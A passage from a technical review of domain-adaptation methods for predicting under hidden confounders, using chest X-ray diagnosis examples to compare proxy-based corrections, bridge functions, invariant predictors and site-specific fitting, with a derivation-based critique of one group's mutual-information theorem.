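
A label-shift correction would give 53%, even with the true diagnosis rate at hospital b.

This procedure requires that the film and the proxy each have at least as many distinct values as there are hidden groups, and that the matrices have enough rank to be inverted. The diagnosis rates must also differ between groups, because equal eigenvalues would leave the eigenvectors undetermined. Every group at the new site must also have appeared in training.

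Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which one of two hidden groups grew from 10% to 90% of cases. The AUROC of standard training fell from 0.956 to 0.686. Correcting for label shift left it at 0.685, and weighting for covariate shift lowered it to 0.327. A neural network designed around the assumed causal graph reached 0.813, compared with 0.673 for a similar network without that structure. With U known in training, the correction reached 0.917. These figures are for the noisiest proxy they tried, with which the eigenvalue method for continuous data did worse than no adaptation.

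### Scoring the proxy instead

Tsai and colleagues look for a *bridge function* instead of recovering the groups. This function scores each value of the proxy so that the average score in each hidden group equals the group's diagnosis rate.

In the example, let m be the score for non-smokers and n the score for smokers. Non-smokers make up 65% of patients with a dense shadow, 75% of whom have a diagnosis, and 40% of patients with a faint shadow, 50% of whom have one. Therefore

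0.65 · m + 0.35 · n = 0.75
0.40 · m + 0.60 · n = 0.50

The solution is m = 1.1 and n = 0.1. A score can exceed one because it isn't a probability. In the first hidden group, the average score is 0.8 · 1.1 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.9, which is the correct diagnosis rate, although we never used the groups to find the scores.

At hospital b, 35% of patients with a dense shadow are non-smokers, so the average score among all patients with a dense shadow is 0.35 · 1.1 + 0.65 · 0.1, or 45%, which matches the earlier answer. This method is simple, but the new hospital must record the proxy. If the concept varies, the hospital must record the concept too, and each value of the concept gets its own pair of scores.

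The method needs no concept when there are several labelled training sites. The equations then come from the sites instead of the two kinds of film above, and the scores can differ from film to film. There must be at least as many sites as hidden groups, and the mix of groups must differ enough between sites.

When the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of sites is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues construct a case in which the bridge function's errors average to zero at every training site but not at the next site. They expect the error to shrink as sites are added if the functions are smooth, but they don't establish how quickly.

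In simulations with three training sites, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.885 at a new site in one task, compared with 0.803 for standard training on the pooled data and 0.943 for a model trained on labels from the new site. In another task, it improved on standard training only slightly, from 0.848 to 0.857.

Tsai and colleagues also used real chest X-rays, where the task was to predict the label "No Finding". They selected cases so that the label applied to 10% of women and 90% of men at one training site, then changed these proportions at the new site. They used the patient's age as the proxy and a numerical summary of the radiology report as the concept. The concept version recovered much of the performance lost to the shift. The version with several sites did not, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that the two training sites were too few or too similar.

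The concept version's success is weak evidence that the method handles hidden confounders, because the labels come from the radiology reports. Giving the method the new site's reports is therefore close to giving it the labels.

Age may also have been a poor proxy. The selected data are a mixture of two fixed groups, one of women without findings and men with findings, and the other of women with findings and men without. If findings become more common with age in the same way for both sexes, the two groups have the same age distribution, so age carries no information about how the mixture has changed. The shift would be easy to correct with sex as Z, since selecting by sex and label leaves P(X|Y,Z) unchanged.

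### How many groups a proxy can separate

Suppose the chronic disease has three grades instead of two.

| | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 90% | 80% | 30% |

At one hospital, all the patients have moderate chronic disease. At another, half have no chronic disease and half have a severe case. Half the patients smoke at both hospitals, so the smoking rate can't distinguish these mixes of patients. But 80% get a diagnosis at the first hospital and 60% at the second. No pair of scores works for all three groups. The pair that fits the groups with no disease and severe disease, 1.1 and 0.1, predicts a diagnosis rate of 60% for the moderate group, when the actual rate is 80%.

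The matrix P(S|U) has two rows here, one for smokers and one for non-smokers, and three columns, one for each group. Its rank is therefore at most two, but separating three groups needs a rank of three. Recording "never", "former" and "current" smoker would add a third row, but the rank would still be two if the moderate group's proportions were exactly halfway between those of the other two groups.

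Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues relax this condition in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*. They merge hidden groups that have the same proxy distribution into one class, and require only that the mix of classes differ enough across training sites. This would help if the first two grades both had 20% smokers, but it doesn't help with the table above, where all three smoking rates differ and the matrix still has rank two.

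Merging can hide changes in the patient mix that affect diagnosis. If the first two grades had the same smoking rate but different diagnosis rates, a hospital's smoking rate wouldn't reveal a shift from patients without the disease to moderate cases. Rahiminasab and colleagues therefore assume that the proxy distinguishes all differences that matter for the outcome.

Their method also chooses the cases for which collecting a proxy is worthwhile, and fine-tunes the bridge function on a few labelled cases from the new site. In their first simulation, under the largest shift, its mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for the method of Tsai and colleagues and 0.73 for training on a few labels from the new site alone. Since their method also uses such labels, its improvement over the method of Tsai and colleagues may not come from the weaker condition. Under the smallest shift, training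 on the few labels alone had a slightly lower error than their method, 0.073 against 0.080.

### One proxy, or one labelled site

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) does not use a concept. It needs only either a proxy in the training data or films from several sites, just one of which has labels. In the second case, the site serves as the proxy. The method allows the disease to cause the film, as in diagnosis from an X-ray, whereas using a concept requires the influence to run from the film to the label.

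They make three assumptions:

1. Within each hidden group, the proxy is independent of the film.
2. The matrix P(S|U) has a rank equal to the number of groups.
3. For each group, there is at least one film whose probability of belonging to that group is at least η, where η is greater than one half.

The third assumption is needed because films and a proxy alone don't determine the groups. In the two-group example, 65% of patients with a dense shadow and 40% of those with a faint one are non-smokers. Hidden groups with 80% and 20% non-smokers would produce these percentages. So would groups with 65% and 40%, if all the dense shadows came from the first group and all the faint ones from the second. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use the diagnoses to choose between such explanations.

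If η equals one, some films belong to each group with certainty, and the proxy's distribution among those films is the group's own distribution. Otherwise, Prashant and colleagues prove that the error in any film's group probabilities is at most of order

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This expression is about 0.01 when η is 0.99, 0.125 when η is 0.9, and 0.5 when η is 0.75. The bound multiplies it by a constant that depends on the number of groups. In the two-group example, a dense shadow has a 75% chance of coming from the first group and a faint shadow has a 67% chance of coming from the second, so η is two-thirds. The expression then equals one, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be wrong by more than one.

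The method works in four steps:

1. Train a network that estimates each film's group probabilities, together with a table of P(S|U), so that the two reproduce the recorded proxy. A penalty favours tables whose most uneven group is as close to uniform as possible, which selects the right table when η is one.
2. Train a "mixture of experts", a network with one final layer for each hidden group. Its prediction is the average of the layers' outputs, weighted by the film's group probabilities.
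3. Estimate the new site's group frequencies from its unlabelled films, as in label shift.
4. Reweight the group probabilities accordingly, leaving the experts unchanged.

If η is too small, the penalty selects the wrong table. In the two-group example, it would select 65% and 40% instead of the true 80% and 20%. The method would then assign every dense shadow to one group and still predict 75% at hospital b, where the correct figure is 45%.

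Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches one for inputs with many features if each feature adds information about the group. But if nearly every film revealed its group, there would be little left to correct, because P(Y|X) doesn't change between sites when the input determines U, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out. Standard training could still fail on a group with few training examples, but the cause would be a lack of data. The method is therefore most useful when a few films reveal their group and many do not.

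On simulated data, accuracy at the new site was 89.6% with a proxy, compared with 48.4% for standard training, and 81.1% with several sites, compared with 46.6%. Prashant and colleagues also ran five tasks with US census data. The first three in the table use a proxy, and one hidden group makes up 5% of the training data but 95% of the test data. The last two use several sites.

| Task | Hidden variable | Standard training | Best of six other methods | Prashant and colleagues |
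|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Age above average | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year ago | State | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

The gains range from negligible to about ten percentage points. The insurance and commuting tasks are favourable because their proxies are artificial copies of the hidden variable, with random errors in 20% and 5% of cases, and so satisfy the first assumption by construction. Only the employment task has real proxies (public insurance and independent living), and its gain over the best competitor is small.

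The method of Tsai and colleagues was one of the six competitors, but the comparison doesn't show how well it can perform. The method needs both a proxy and several sites, and Prashant and colleagues replaced the missing one with random noise.

The methods differ in the data they need:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Labelled films with a proxy and a concept, from one site | Unlabelled films |
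| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Labelled films with a proxy and a concept, from one site | Unlabelled films with the proxy and the concept |
| Tsai and colleagues, with several sites | Labelled films with a proxy, from at least as many sites as hidden groups | Unlabelled films with the proxy |
| Prashant and colleagues, with a proxy | Labelled films with a proxy, from one site | Unlabelled films |
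| Prashant and colleagues, with several sites | Labelled films from one site and unlabelled films from others | Unlabelled films |

### Adding the proxy to Z

A simpler option is to treat smoking as an ordinary confounder and correct for P(Y|Z) as CoPA does. Suppose hospital b knows its true diagnosis rates, 48% among non-smokers and 32% among smokers. The table gives the probability of a diagnosis given a dense shadow.

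| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital a | 85% | 56% |
| Hospital b, corrected with smoking as Z | 61% | 45% |
| Hospital b, true value | 64% | 35% |

The correction helps but leaves a large error for smokers. They are still a mix of patients with and without the chronic disease, and the mix differs between the hospitals, as it did when clerks recorded the wrong scanner for some films. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. Using smoking to recover the hidden groups gives the correct figures, 64% and 35%. A bridge function doesn't give separate figures for smokers and non-smokers, but it gives the correct figure, 45%, for all patients with a dense shadow.

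This accuracy depends on the proxy conditions. Adding smoking to Z doesn't require smoking to be independent of the film within each group, or the number of groups to be known. If smoking itself changes how lungs look, the matrix calculation above is invalid, and smoking belongs in Z anyway.

Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues compared the two uses of a proxy on real data in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025). They estimated how much being listed first in Expedia's search results increases the chance that a user clicks on a hotel. Features such as a central location can affect both rank and clicks, so they used price as a proxy for these features. Expedia had ranked the hotels at random for some searches, which provided a reference value for the effect.

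Using price to correct for the hidden features gave an average error of 0.044 in the click probability across 18 hotels. Adjusting for price as though it were the confounder gave 0.053, and making no adjustment gave 0.051. The differences are small, and the experiment concerns a causal effect rather than a prediction, but treating the proxy as the confounder gave no benefit here. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues cite a proof that this adjustment does reduce bias when the confounder acts monotonically, meaning that its effect always goes in the same direction.

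### Can the conditions be checked?

The most common objection to proxy methods is that they replace one untestable assumption with several. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concede that their conditions usually cannot be tested, because nobody observes the confounder U.

Some warning signs are visible, though. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues require the matrix of proxy frequencies, with one column for each site, to have a rank at least equal to the number of hidden groups. They show that otherwise the data generally don't determine the answer. Both the matrix and its condition number are observable, and the condition number is large when the matrix is close to losing rank. In their simulations, errors grew with the condition number, so a large value is a reason to distrust the estimate. Rahiminasab and colleagues propose a similar check.

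These checks can reveal a proxy that is too weak for a given number of groups, but they can't rule out more hidden groups. With smoking as a yes-or-no proxy, the observed rank is at most two, whether there are two hidden groups or three. Prashant and colleagues choose the number of groups by adding more until the proxy's predictions stop improving. This method has the same limitation.

Having more equations than unknowns gives another way to test the assumptions. In the bridge example, two kinds of film gave two equations for two scores, so a solution was certain. A third kind of film would add an equation but no score. If no pair of scores satisfied all three equations, at least one assumption would have to be false. Finding such a pair would not prove the assumptions right, because wrong ones might still happen to fit.

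### Groups that are new, and mechanisms that change

Suppose hospital b also treats former shipyard workers with asbestos damage, and hospital a has no such patients. The method would divide these patients between the two groups it learned in training. As with the opacity flag earlier, a perfect fit wouldn't reveal the mistake. More detailed films might show that these patients are unlike any in training, but finding out how often they get a diagnosis requires labels.

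With strong enough assumptions, a method can extrapolate to confounder values that never occurred in training. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues do this for a continuous confounder without a proxy. They assume that all the relations are linear and that the confounder doesn't affect some combinations of the input features. Their method searches for these combinations by penalising those whose variances and covariances differ between the training data and the new site's unlabelled data. It then predicts from the remaining combinations, which discards useful information along with the unstable part. In the earlier example, the confounder influences the only input, so the method would have nothing stable to predict from.

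P(X,Y|U) may also differ between the sites. As with the projection earlier, the latent shift assumption fails if U is the unrecorded scanner, because the share of sick patients on each scanner differs between the sites. The assumption holds if U is the combination of scanner and disease, but U then has four values, which makes the other conditions much harder to meet.

The proxy then needs at least four values and must carry information about both the scanner and the disease. Tsai and colleagues' method would need at least four labelled sites. For Prashant and colleagues' guarantee, some films must almost certainly come from each of the four combinations. The eigenvalue method fails because the probability of disease is 1 in two of the groups and 0 in the other two, so the eigenvalues coincide.

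Newer methods allow more to differ between sites. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues let the site affect X directly, as long as the outcome depends on X and U in the same way everywhere. This assumption is more plausible for a hotel's rank than for a chest film, where P(X|Y,U) is more likely to be stable than P(Y|X,U). *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that learns a compact summary of the input and separates it into causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. Under the method's assumptions, unlabelled data from the new site determine how the label depends on its causes there and how the label's effects depend on the label.

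## Ignoring the confounder, or fitting each site separately

The corrections described so far keep the information in Z and adjust for its new frequencies. Researchers have also tried two other strategies. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same at every site, so it needs no correction when the frequencies of Z change. A site-specific predictor learns the relation between film and disease separately for each hospital, because that relation differs between hospitals. Either would be valuable if it worked with an incomplete Z.

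### Invariance to a recorded confounder

Let Z be the projection and f(X) a model's score for a film. The score satisfies *separation* if, among patients with the same disease status Y, it has the same distribution on AP and PA films, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

Write R(y,z) for the model's average loss among cases with label y and confounder z. Its average loss at site e is

Σ_y P_e(y) · Σ_z P_e(z|y) · R(y,z)

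A stable mechanism makes R(y,z) the same at every site. Separation also makes R the same for every z, so P_e(z|y) no longer affects the average loss. The model therefore has the same average loss at all hospitals with the same disease frequency, however they assign their machines. Sun and colleagues credit this result to Yi and colleagues. If the disease frequency differs, one can apply an ordinary label-shift correction to the score, because its distribution given Y is stable.

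A simple way to train such a model is to drop or reweight training films until the disease is equally common in both projections. The projection alone then doesn't help to predict the disease. According to Sun and colleagues, Makar and colleagues proved that the best model for such balanced data has the same average loss at every site if the association between Y and Z is *purely spurious*. This means that some summary e(X) of the film has two properties:

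- Given e(X) and Z, the rest of the film contains no information about Y.
- Given Y, the summary e(X) is independent of Z.

In other words, the disease and the projection leave separate traces, such as a clouded lung and the printed word "PORTABLE". (An appendix to the same paper leaves Z out of the first property. That can't be right, because a film that reveals its projection then tells us something more about the disease whenever the two are associated.)

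Hospitals A and B from the earlier example don't meet this condition if the shadow is the only visible feature. Disease and projection both make the shadow more likely, so its frequency among pneumonia patients depends on how many of them get an AP film. Balancing the training data doesn't change that. Sun and colleagues argue that pure spuriousness is more plausible for rich inputs. For example, a network given an image with both a wide heart and the signs of an AP film could correct for the magnification, which isn't possible with a single yes-or-no feature.

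Invariance to Z does not protect against an omitted confounder W. In the unrecorded-scanner example, suppose that the opacity flag behaves identically on AP and PA films and that half the patients at each site are sick. A rule that diagnoses disease whenever the flag appears then satisfies separation for the projection. But it misclassifies 20% of patients at site a and 37.5% at site b, because the two sites assign their scanners differently. The loss among sick patients is an average over P_e(W|Y), and a constraint on Z does not keep that average fixed.

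The confounder can also be the source of the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies "provenance shift", a change in the relation between data source and label, and derives a training objective from its connection with invariance. With the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH films, this objective would stop a model from improving its predictions by recognising the hospital. It would protect against a different mix of those two hospitals, but not against features specific to a third.

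### Site labels in place of the confounder

Even if nobody recorded the confounder, differences between labelled training sites may reveal which features are unstable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a summary of the input on which the same final classifier performs best at every training site.

This condition suits prediction from causes, provided no hidden cause shifts, but it suits diagnosis less well. In the earlier example, when the flag had a stable mechanism, it meant a 75% chance of disease at a site where half the AP patients were sick and a 25% chance at a site where a tenth were. No single classifier gives the right probability at both sites, so IRM would reject the flag, even though a prevalence correction would make it usable. Reweighting the training sites to a common disease frequency removes the problem.

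One can instead look for features whose distribution *given the label* is the same at every site. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that useful features of this kind exist. One of its algorithms finds them from several labelled sites, then uses them to correct for label shift at the new site.

Holding the label fixed is essential. Suppose a mark appears on 80% of sick patients' films and 20% of healthy patients' films at one hospital, and these percentages are reversed at a second. If half the patients are sick at each hospital, the mark appears on half the films at both. A method that only matches the overall distribution of features would therefore keep the mark, and a classifier that learned to rely on it at the first hospital would fall from 80% accuracy there to 20% at the second. Wu and colleagues call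 this label flipping, and show how invariant features can help detect it without labels from the new site.

These methods can protect against an omitted confounder only if its distribution varied between the training sites. With labelled films from sites a and b, the comparison within each disease status described earlier would show that the flag is unstable. If every training hospital assigned its scanners as site a does, the flag would pass the comparison and then fail at site b. An invariant model also has to discard the flag, which a hospital that recorded the scanner could keep using. Wu and colleagues note that methods based on invariant features are often not the top performers for this reason.

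### Keeping the unstable part for later

Jiang and Veitch try to reduce this loss of information. They assume that Z exists but that nobody recorded it, and that the input has one part that Z affects and another that it doesn't. The unaffected part must not influence the affected part, as when one can change the animal in a photograph without changing the background. Their method, ACTIR, learns a stable score g(X) and a summary h(X) of the unstable features, and adds them differently at each site:

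f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e · h(X)

Here f_e is the score on the log-odds scale, and M_e is a set of weights for site e. At a new site, one can use g alone or fit new weights to a few labelled cases.

Jiang and Veitch separate the two parts using the fact that g(X) and h(X) are independent given Y under their causal graph. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a wrong split can also satisfy it. In practice they enforce only a weaker condition, that certain averages equal zero. The guarantee that the best invariant predictor at one site is the best at all sites also requires equal label frequencies.

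In this version of the coloured digits, 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that relies on shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour matches the label for 95% and 70% of images at the two training sites, but only 10% at the test site. The tissue slides come from five hospitals: three for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing.

| Method | Digits, new site | Digits, after 10 labelled examples | Tissue slides, new hospital |
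|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.2% | 27.3% | 70.8% |
| IRM | 60.0% | 60.2% | 71.6% |
| ACTIR | 70.3% | 85.3% | 77.7% |

The second column shows the benefit of keeping h. Ten labels were enough to learn that the relation between colour and label had reversed, which raised accuracy above the 75% achievable from shape alone. The comparison isn't entirely blind, because the relation was also reversed at the site used to choose settings, where colour agreed with the label 20% of the time.

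The method did less well on a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. When sketches were the new site, it scored 62.1%, against 65.4% for standard training. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training sites weren't diverse enough, since all the training images had colour and the sketches had none. An omitted confounder that barely varies in training would cause the same problem. Jiang and Veitch offer no formal guarantee that the method finds the right split, and suggest that such a guarantee might depend on how diverse the training sites are.

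### Invariant and adapted models compared

Sun and colleagues compared invariant models with their own method, TTLSA, which estimates the new frequencies of label and confounder from unlabelled images. They used the coloured digits and the Stanford chest films, with sex as the confounder in the films. For both datasets, the 21 test mixes mentioned earlier are blends of two extremes in which label and confounder are perfectly correlated, but in opposite directions. The training mix was 95% of one extreme and 5% of the other.

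One of the two invariant models used a subsample with equal numbers of every combination of label and confounder. The other used logit adjustment, which removes the training frequencies from the model's scores during training.

The AUROC of standard training declined steadily as the test mix moved away from the training mix, while that of the invariant models stayed roughly flat. TTLSA's curve was U-shaped, matching the invariant models at the even mix and exceeding them on both sides. At the even mix, knowing the patient's sex doesn't help to predict the disease, so an invariant model loses nothing by ignoring it. Towards either extreme, sex becomes informative, but only a model that accounts for the direction of the association can use it. The methods ranked similarly when the inputs were the chest films' pixels instead of numerical summaries.

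This is a fair comparison when Z is complete, but it can't show how well either strategy works when a confounder is omitted. The team varied only how often each combination of label and confounder occurred. Within each combination, the distribution of everything else, including any W, stayed the same apart from chance variation.

The team also compared the methods on the bird and toxic-comment benchmarks described earlier, and added group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group, where a group is a combination of label and confounder. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy. TTLSA's worst-group figures come from the logit-adjusted model before adaptation.

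| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Comments, average | Comments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.2% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.1% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 79.7% |
| Balanced subsample | 93.5% | 88.9% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| TTLSA | 95.2% | 88.4% | 85.0% | 79.3% |

Adaptation had the best average on the bird benchmark, while standard training had the best average on the comment benchmark, consistent with the opposite shifts described earlier. On the comment benchmark, the balanced subsample scored 8.4 percentage points below standard training. Two other benchmarks had little or no shift, and TTLSA and standard training scored within half a point of each other on both.

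A model with good average accuracy can also do poorly on a rare group. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and sex as the confounder, the logit-adjusted model classified 84.7% of its worst group correctly. After adaptation to the test frequencies, it classified only 51.3% of the same group correctly. Multiplying by a low frequency makes the model less likely to predict a rare combination, which improves average accuracy but lowers accuracy on that group. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that predictions based on attributes such as sex are forbidden in some applications, where an invariant model may be preferable even if it is less accurate.

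### Why more variables help

Invariant methods have done worse on tabular data. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, assembled 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment, education and politics. For each, they chose a conservative set of causes of the label and a wider set of arguable causes. Models that used every available variable did better at new sites than models restricted to causes, although the restricted models should lose less performance there if causal relations are the stable ones.

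Reddy and colleagues, whose benchmarks overlap with these, attribute both this result and the weakness of invariant methods to hidden confounding. Their earlier comparison of variable sets used the same classification of variables, and the set containing only clear causes did worst. The following table compares methods that all had access to every variable. V-REx is an invariant method that penalises differences in loss between sites.

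| Method | Accuracy at the training sites | Accuracy at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (standard training) | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network (standard training) | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 59.7% | 63.1% |

IRM and V-REx do badly even at the training sites, so a change of site can't fully explain their poor results. These figures are averages over five random settings per method, which puts methods that depend on a well-chosen penalty at a disadvantage. Group DRO is only one point behind the ordinary neural network at new sites, a smaller gap than the 3.7 points between the two forms of standard training.

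The argument from hidden confounding is easiest to see in Simpson's paradox, where a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose Y = X − 2U plus noise, and the hidden U equals 1, 2 and 3 at three sites, where X also averages 1, 2 and 3. Within each site, Y rises by one unit for each unit of X. But the site averages of Y are −1, −2 and −3, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards if X varies less within sites than between them. Giving each site its own intercept (−2, −4 and −6) recovers the correct slope.

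Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn such site-specific relations instead of a single invariant one, and should include non-causal variables that carry information about U. They cite Prashant and colleagues' mixture of experts as a step in this direction.

However, learning the relation at each old site doesn't reveal the intercept at a new one. If X averages 4 at the new site, the pattern suggests that U is 4 and the intercept is −8, so a case with X = 4 should have Y = −4. But if X averages 4 for some other reason and U is 1, the correct prediction is 2.

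Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show when an additional variable helps prediction. In their main example, an outcome has one observed and one unobserved cause, and a third variable is an effect of both causes. Including the third variable improves predictions at new sites when the causes shift, because it is a proxy for the unobserved cause. But including it can make predictions worse when the proxy itself is disturbed at a site, for example by a change in laboratory assay, so no fixed set of variables is best for every shift.

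Their method therefore learns, from many training sites, which summaries of the unlabelled data indicate that a proxy is reliable. For example, extra noise in the proxy raises its variance and weakens its correlation with the observed cause. The method beat fixed choices of variables in simulations and on data about bike sharing and income. Like ACTIR, it depends on the training sites including the kind of shift that occurs later.

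Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation of the benchmark results in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In the three tasks where models using all the variables had the largest advantage, many of the supposed causes, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the least stable relation to the label, while many non-causal variables barely shifted. Using all the variables works well when the non-causal ones happen to be stable. In a simulation where the relation between the non-causal variables and the label reversed at the new site, the model restricted to the cause did better.

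Machlanski and colleagues say the "causes" are unstable either because someone classified the variables wrongly or because there are unmeasured confounders. Their finding is therefore compatible with hidden confounding but doesn't establish it.

### Testing the argument for site-specific relations

Reddy and colleagues find shifts in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) in all eight benchmarks they measure, and they take this as a sign of hidden confounding. But all four shifts can occur without it. Suppose one hospital has older patients than another and, unlike the other, counts "possible pneumonia" as a positive label. The age difference changes P(X), the labeling difference changes P(Y|X), and together they will normally change P(Y) and P(X|Y) as well, even though no hidden variable affects both X and Y.

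The team measured shifts using mutual information, written I(Y;E), which is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of uncertainty, so its mutual information with any variable can't exceed one bit. But the reported values for the shift in P(Y|X), measured by I(Y;E|X), are above that limit in seven of the eight benchmarks, where they lie between 1.88 and 2.13.

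Mutual information also obeys a chain rule. Let A be any summary of X that a model uses. The information that A and Y together contain about the site doesn't depend on which one we count first:

I(A;E) + I(Y;E|A) = I(Y;E) + I(A;E|Y)

With A = X, this gives the fourth measurement from the other three. For hospital readmission, the reported values are 0.097 for I(X;E), 0.068 for I(Y;E) and 0.107 for I(X;E|Y), which imply that I(Y;E|X) is 0.078, but the reported value is 2.032. Across the eight benchmarks, the implied values range from 0.02 to 0.42. Reddy and colleagues' published code uses npeet, a library of estimators based largely on distances between data points. Applying an estimator meant for continuous variables to a yes-or-no label could produce values like 2.032, though the code's description doesn't show whether this happened.

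The chain rule also undermines the main theorem. When X causes Y, the proof uses two inequalities:

I(A;E|Y) ≥ I(A;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|A)

Rearranging the chain rule gives

I(A;E|Y) − I(A;E) = I(Y;E|A) − I(Y;E)

The first inequality requires the left-hand side to be zero or more, and the second requires the right-hand side to be zero or less. Both can hold only if both sides are zero. When Y causes X, the proof reverses both inequalities and has the same problem. It wrongly infers from an open path in a causal graph that conditioning must increase the information. The graph shows which variables can be dependent, but not how strongly.

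From these inequalities the theorem derives an equality for a prediction Ŷ that a model computes from A:

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(A;Y|E) − I(A;Y|Ŷ)

The claim is not true in general. It implies that a model is exactly as informative as the relations within the sites allow, less whatever the model fails to use from A, and a counterexample shows otherwise. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of films, and a hidden factor that differs between them affects both the disease and the film. At the first, 60% of patients are sick, and a mark appears on the films of exactly those patients. At the second, 40% are sick, and the mark appears on the films of exactly the healthy patients.

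Within each hospital, the mark determines the disease, so I(A;Y|E) is 0.97 bits. In the pooled data, half the patients are sick whether or not their film is marked. A prediction that repeats the mark therefore has no information about the disease, but the equality would give it 0.97 bits. The missing term is I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|A), which the theorem wrongly sets to zero for every hidden confounder.

A later version of the paper appeared at a conference in 2026, with the same central claim in its abstract. The conference slides, *When Shifts Happen* by Abbavaram (Reddy in the earlier version), Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, repeat the paired inequalities and the equality without addressing this difficulty. The slides also state that adding an informative variable always makes P(Y|X) more stable. In their graph, the site affects the proxy only through the hidden confounder, so it excludes the disturbed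 proxies that Zuo and Wang found harmful.

The same group has since argued in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) that boosting methods such as XGBoost do well because they implicitly find groups of cases in which relations are stable. The paper's slides start from the same equality. The experimental findings about boosting may still be right, but the equality can't be the reason.

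Even without the theorem, if a hidden confounder changes P(Y|X) between sites, no single predictor based on X alone gives the best probabilities at every site. Invariance may still be useful, because a predictor can be reliable without being the best at each site. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026), for example, develops a notion of invariance specifically for prediction with hidden confounders.

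### Labels from the new site

If a site has labels, fitting it separately avoids the need for a complete Z. P_b(Y|X) already averages over the local mix of scanners, diseases and other unrecorded factors, so one can estimate it without knowing what W is.

In the scanner example, correcting with the true prevalence gave flagged AP films at site b a 25% chance of disease, when the correct figure was 14.3%. If the hospital labelled 190 randomly chosen AP films, about 100 would have the flag. The share of those 100 that came from sick patients would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to show that 25% is too high.

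A whole image network needs far more labels than one flag does, so methods such as ACTIR refit only a small part of the model. On the tissue slides, Jiang and Veitch found that a small labelled set from the new hospital improved ACTIR considerably, while the other methods needed more examples to improve clearly. The labels must also come from the patients the hospital will use the model on, and they go out of date. If site b later changes which patients it sends to which scanner, P_b(Y|X) changes again, even though the scanners and the disease are the same.
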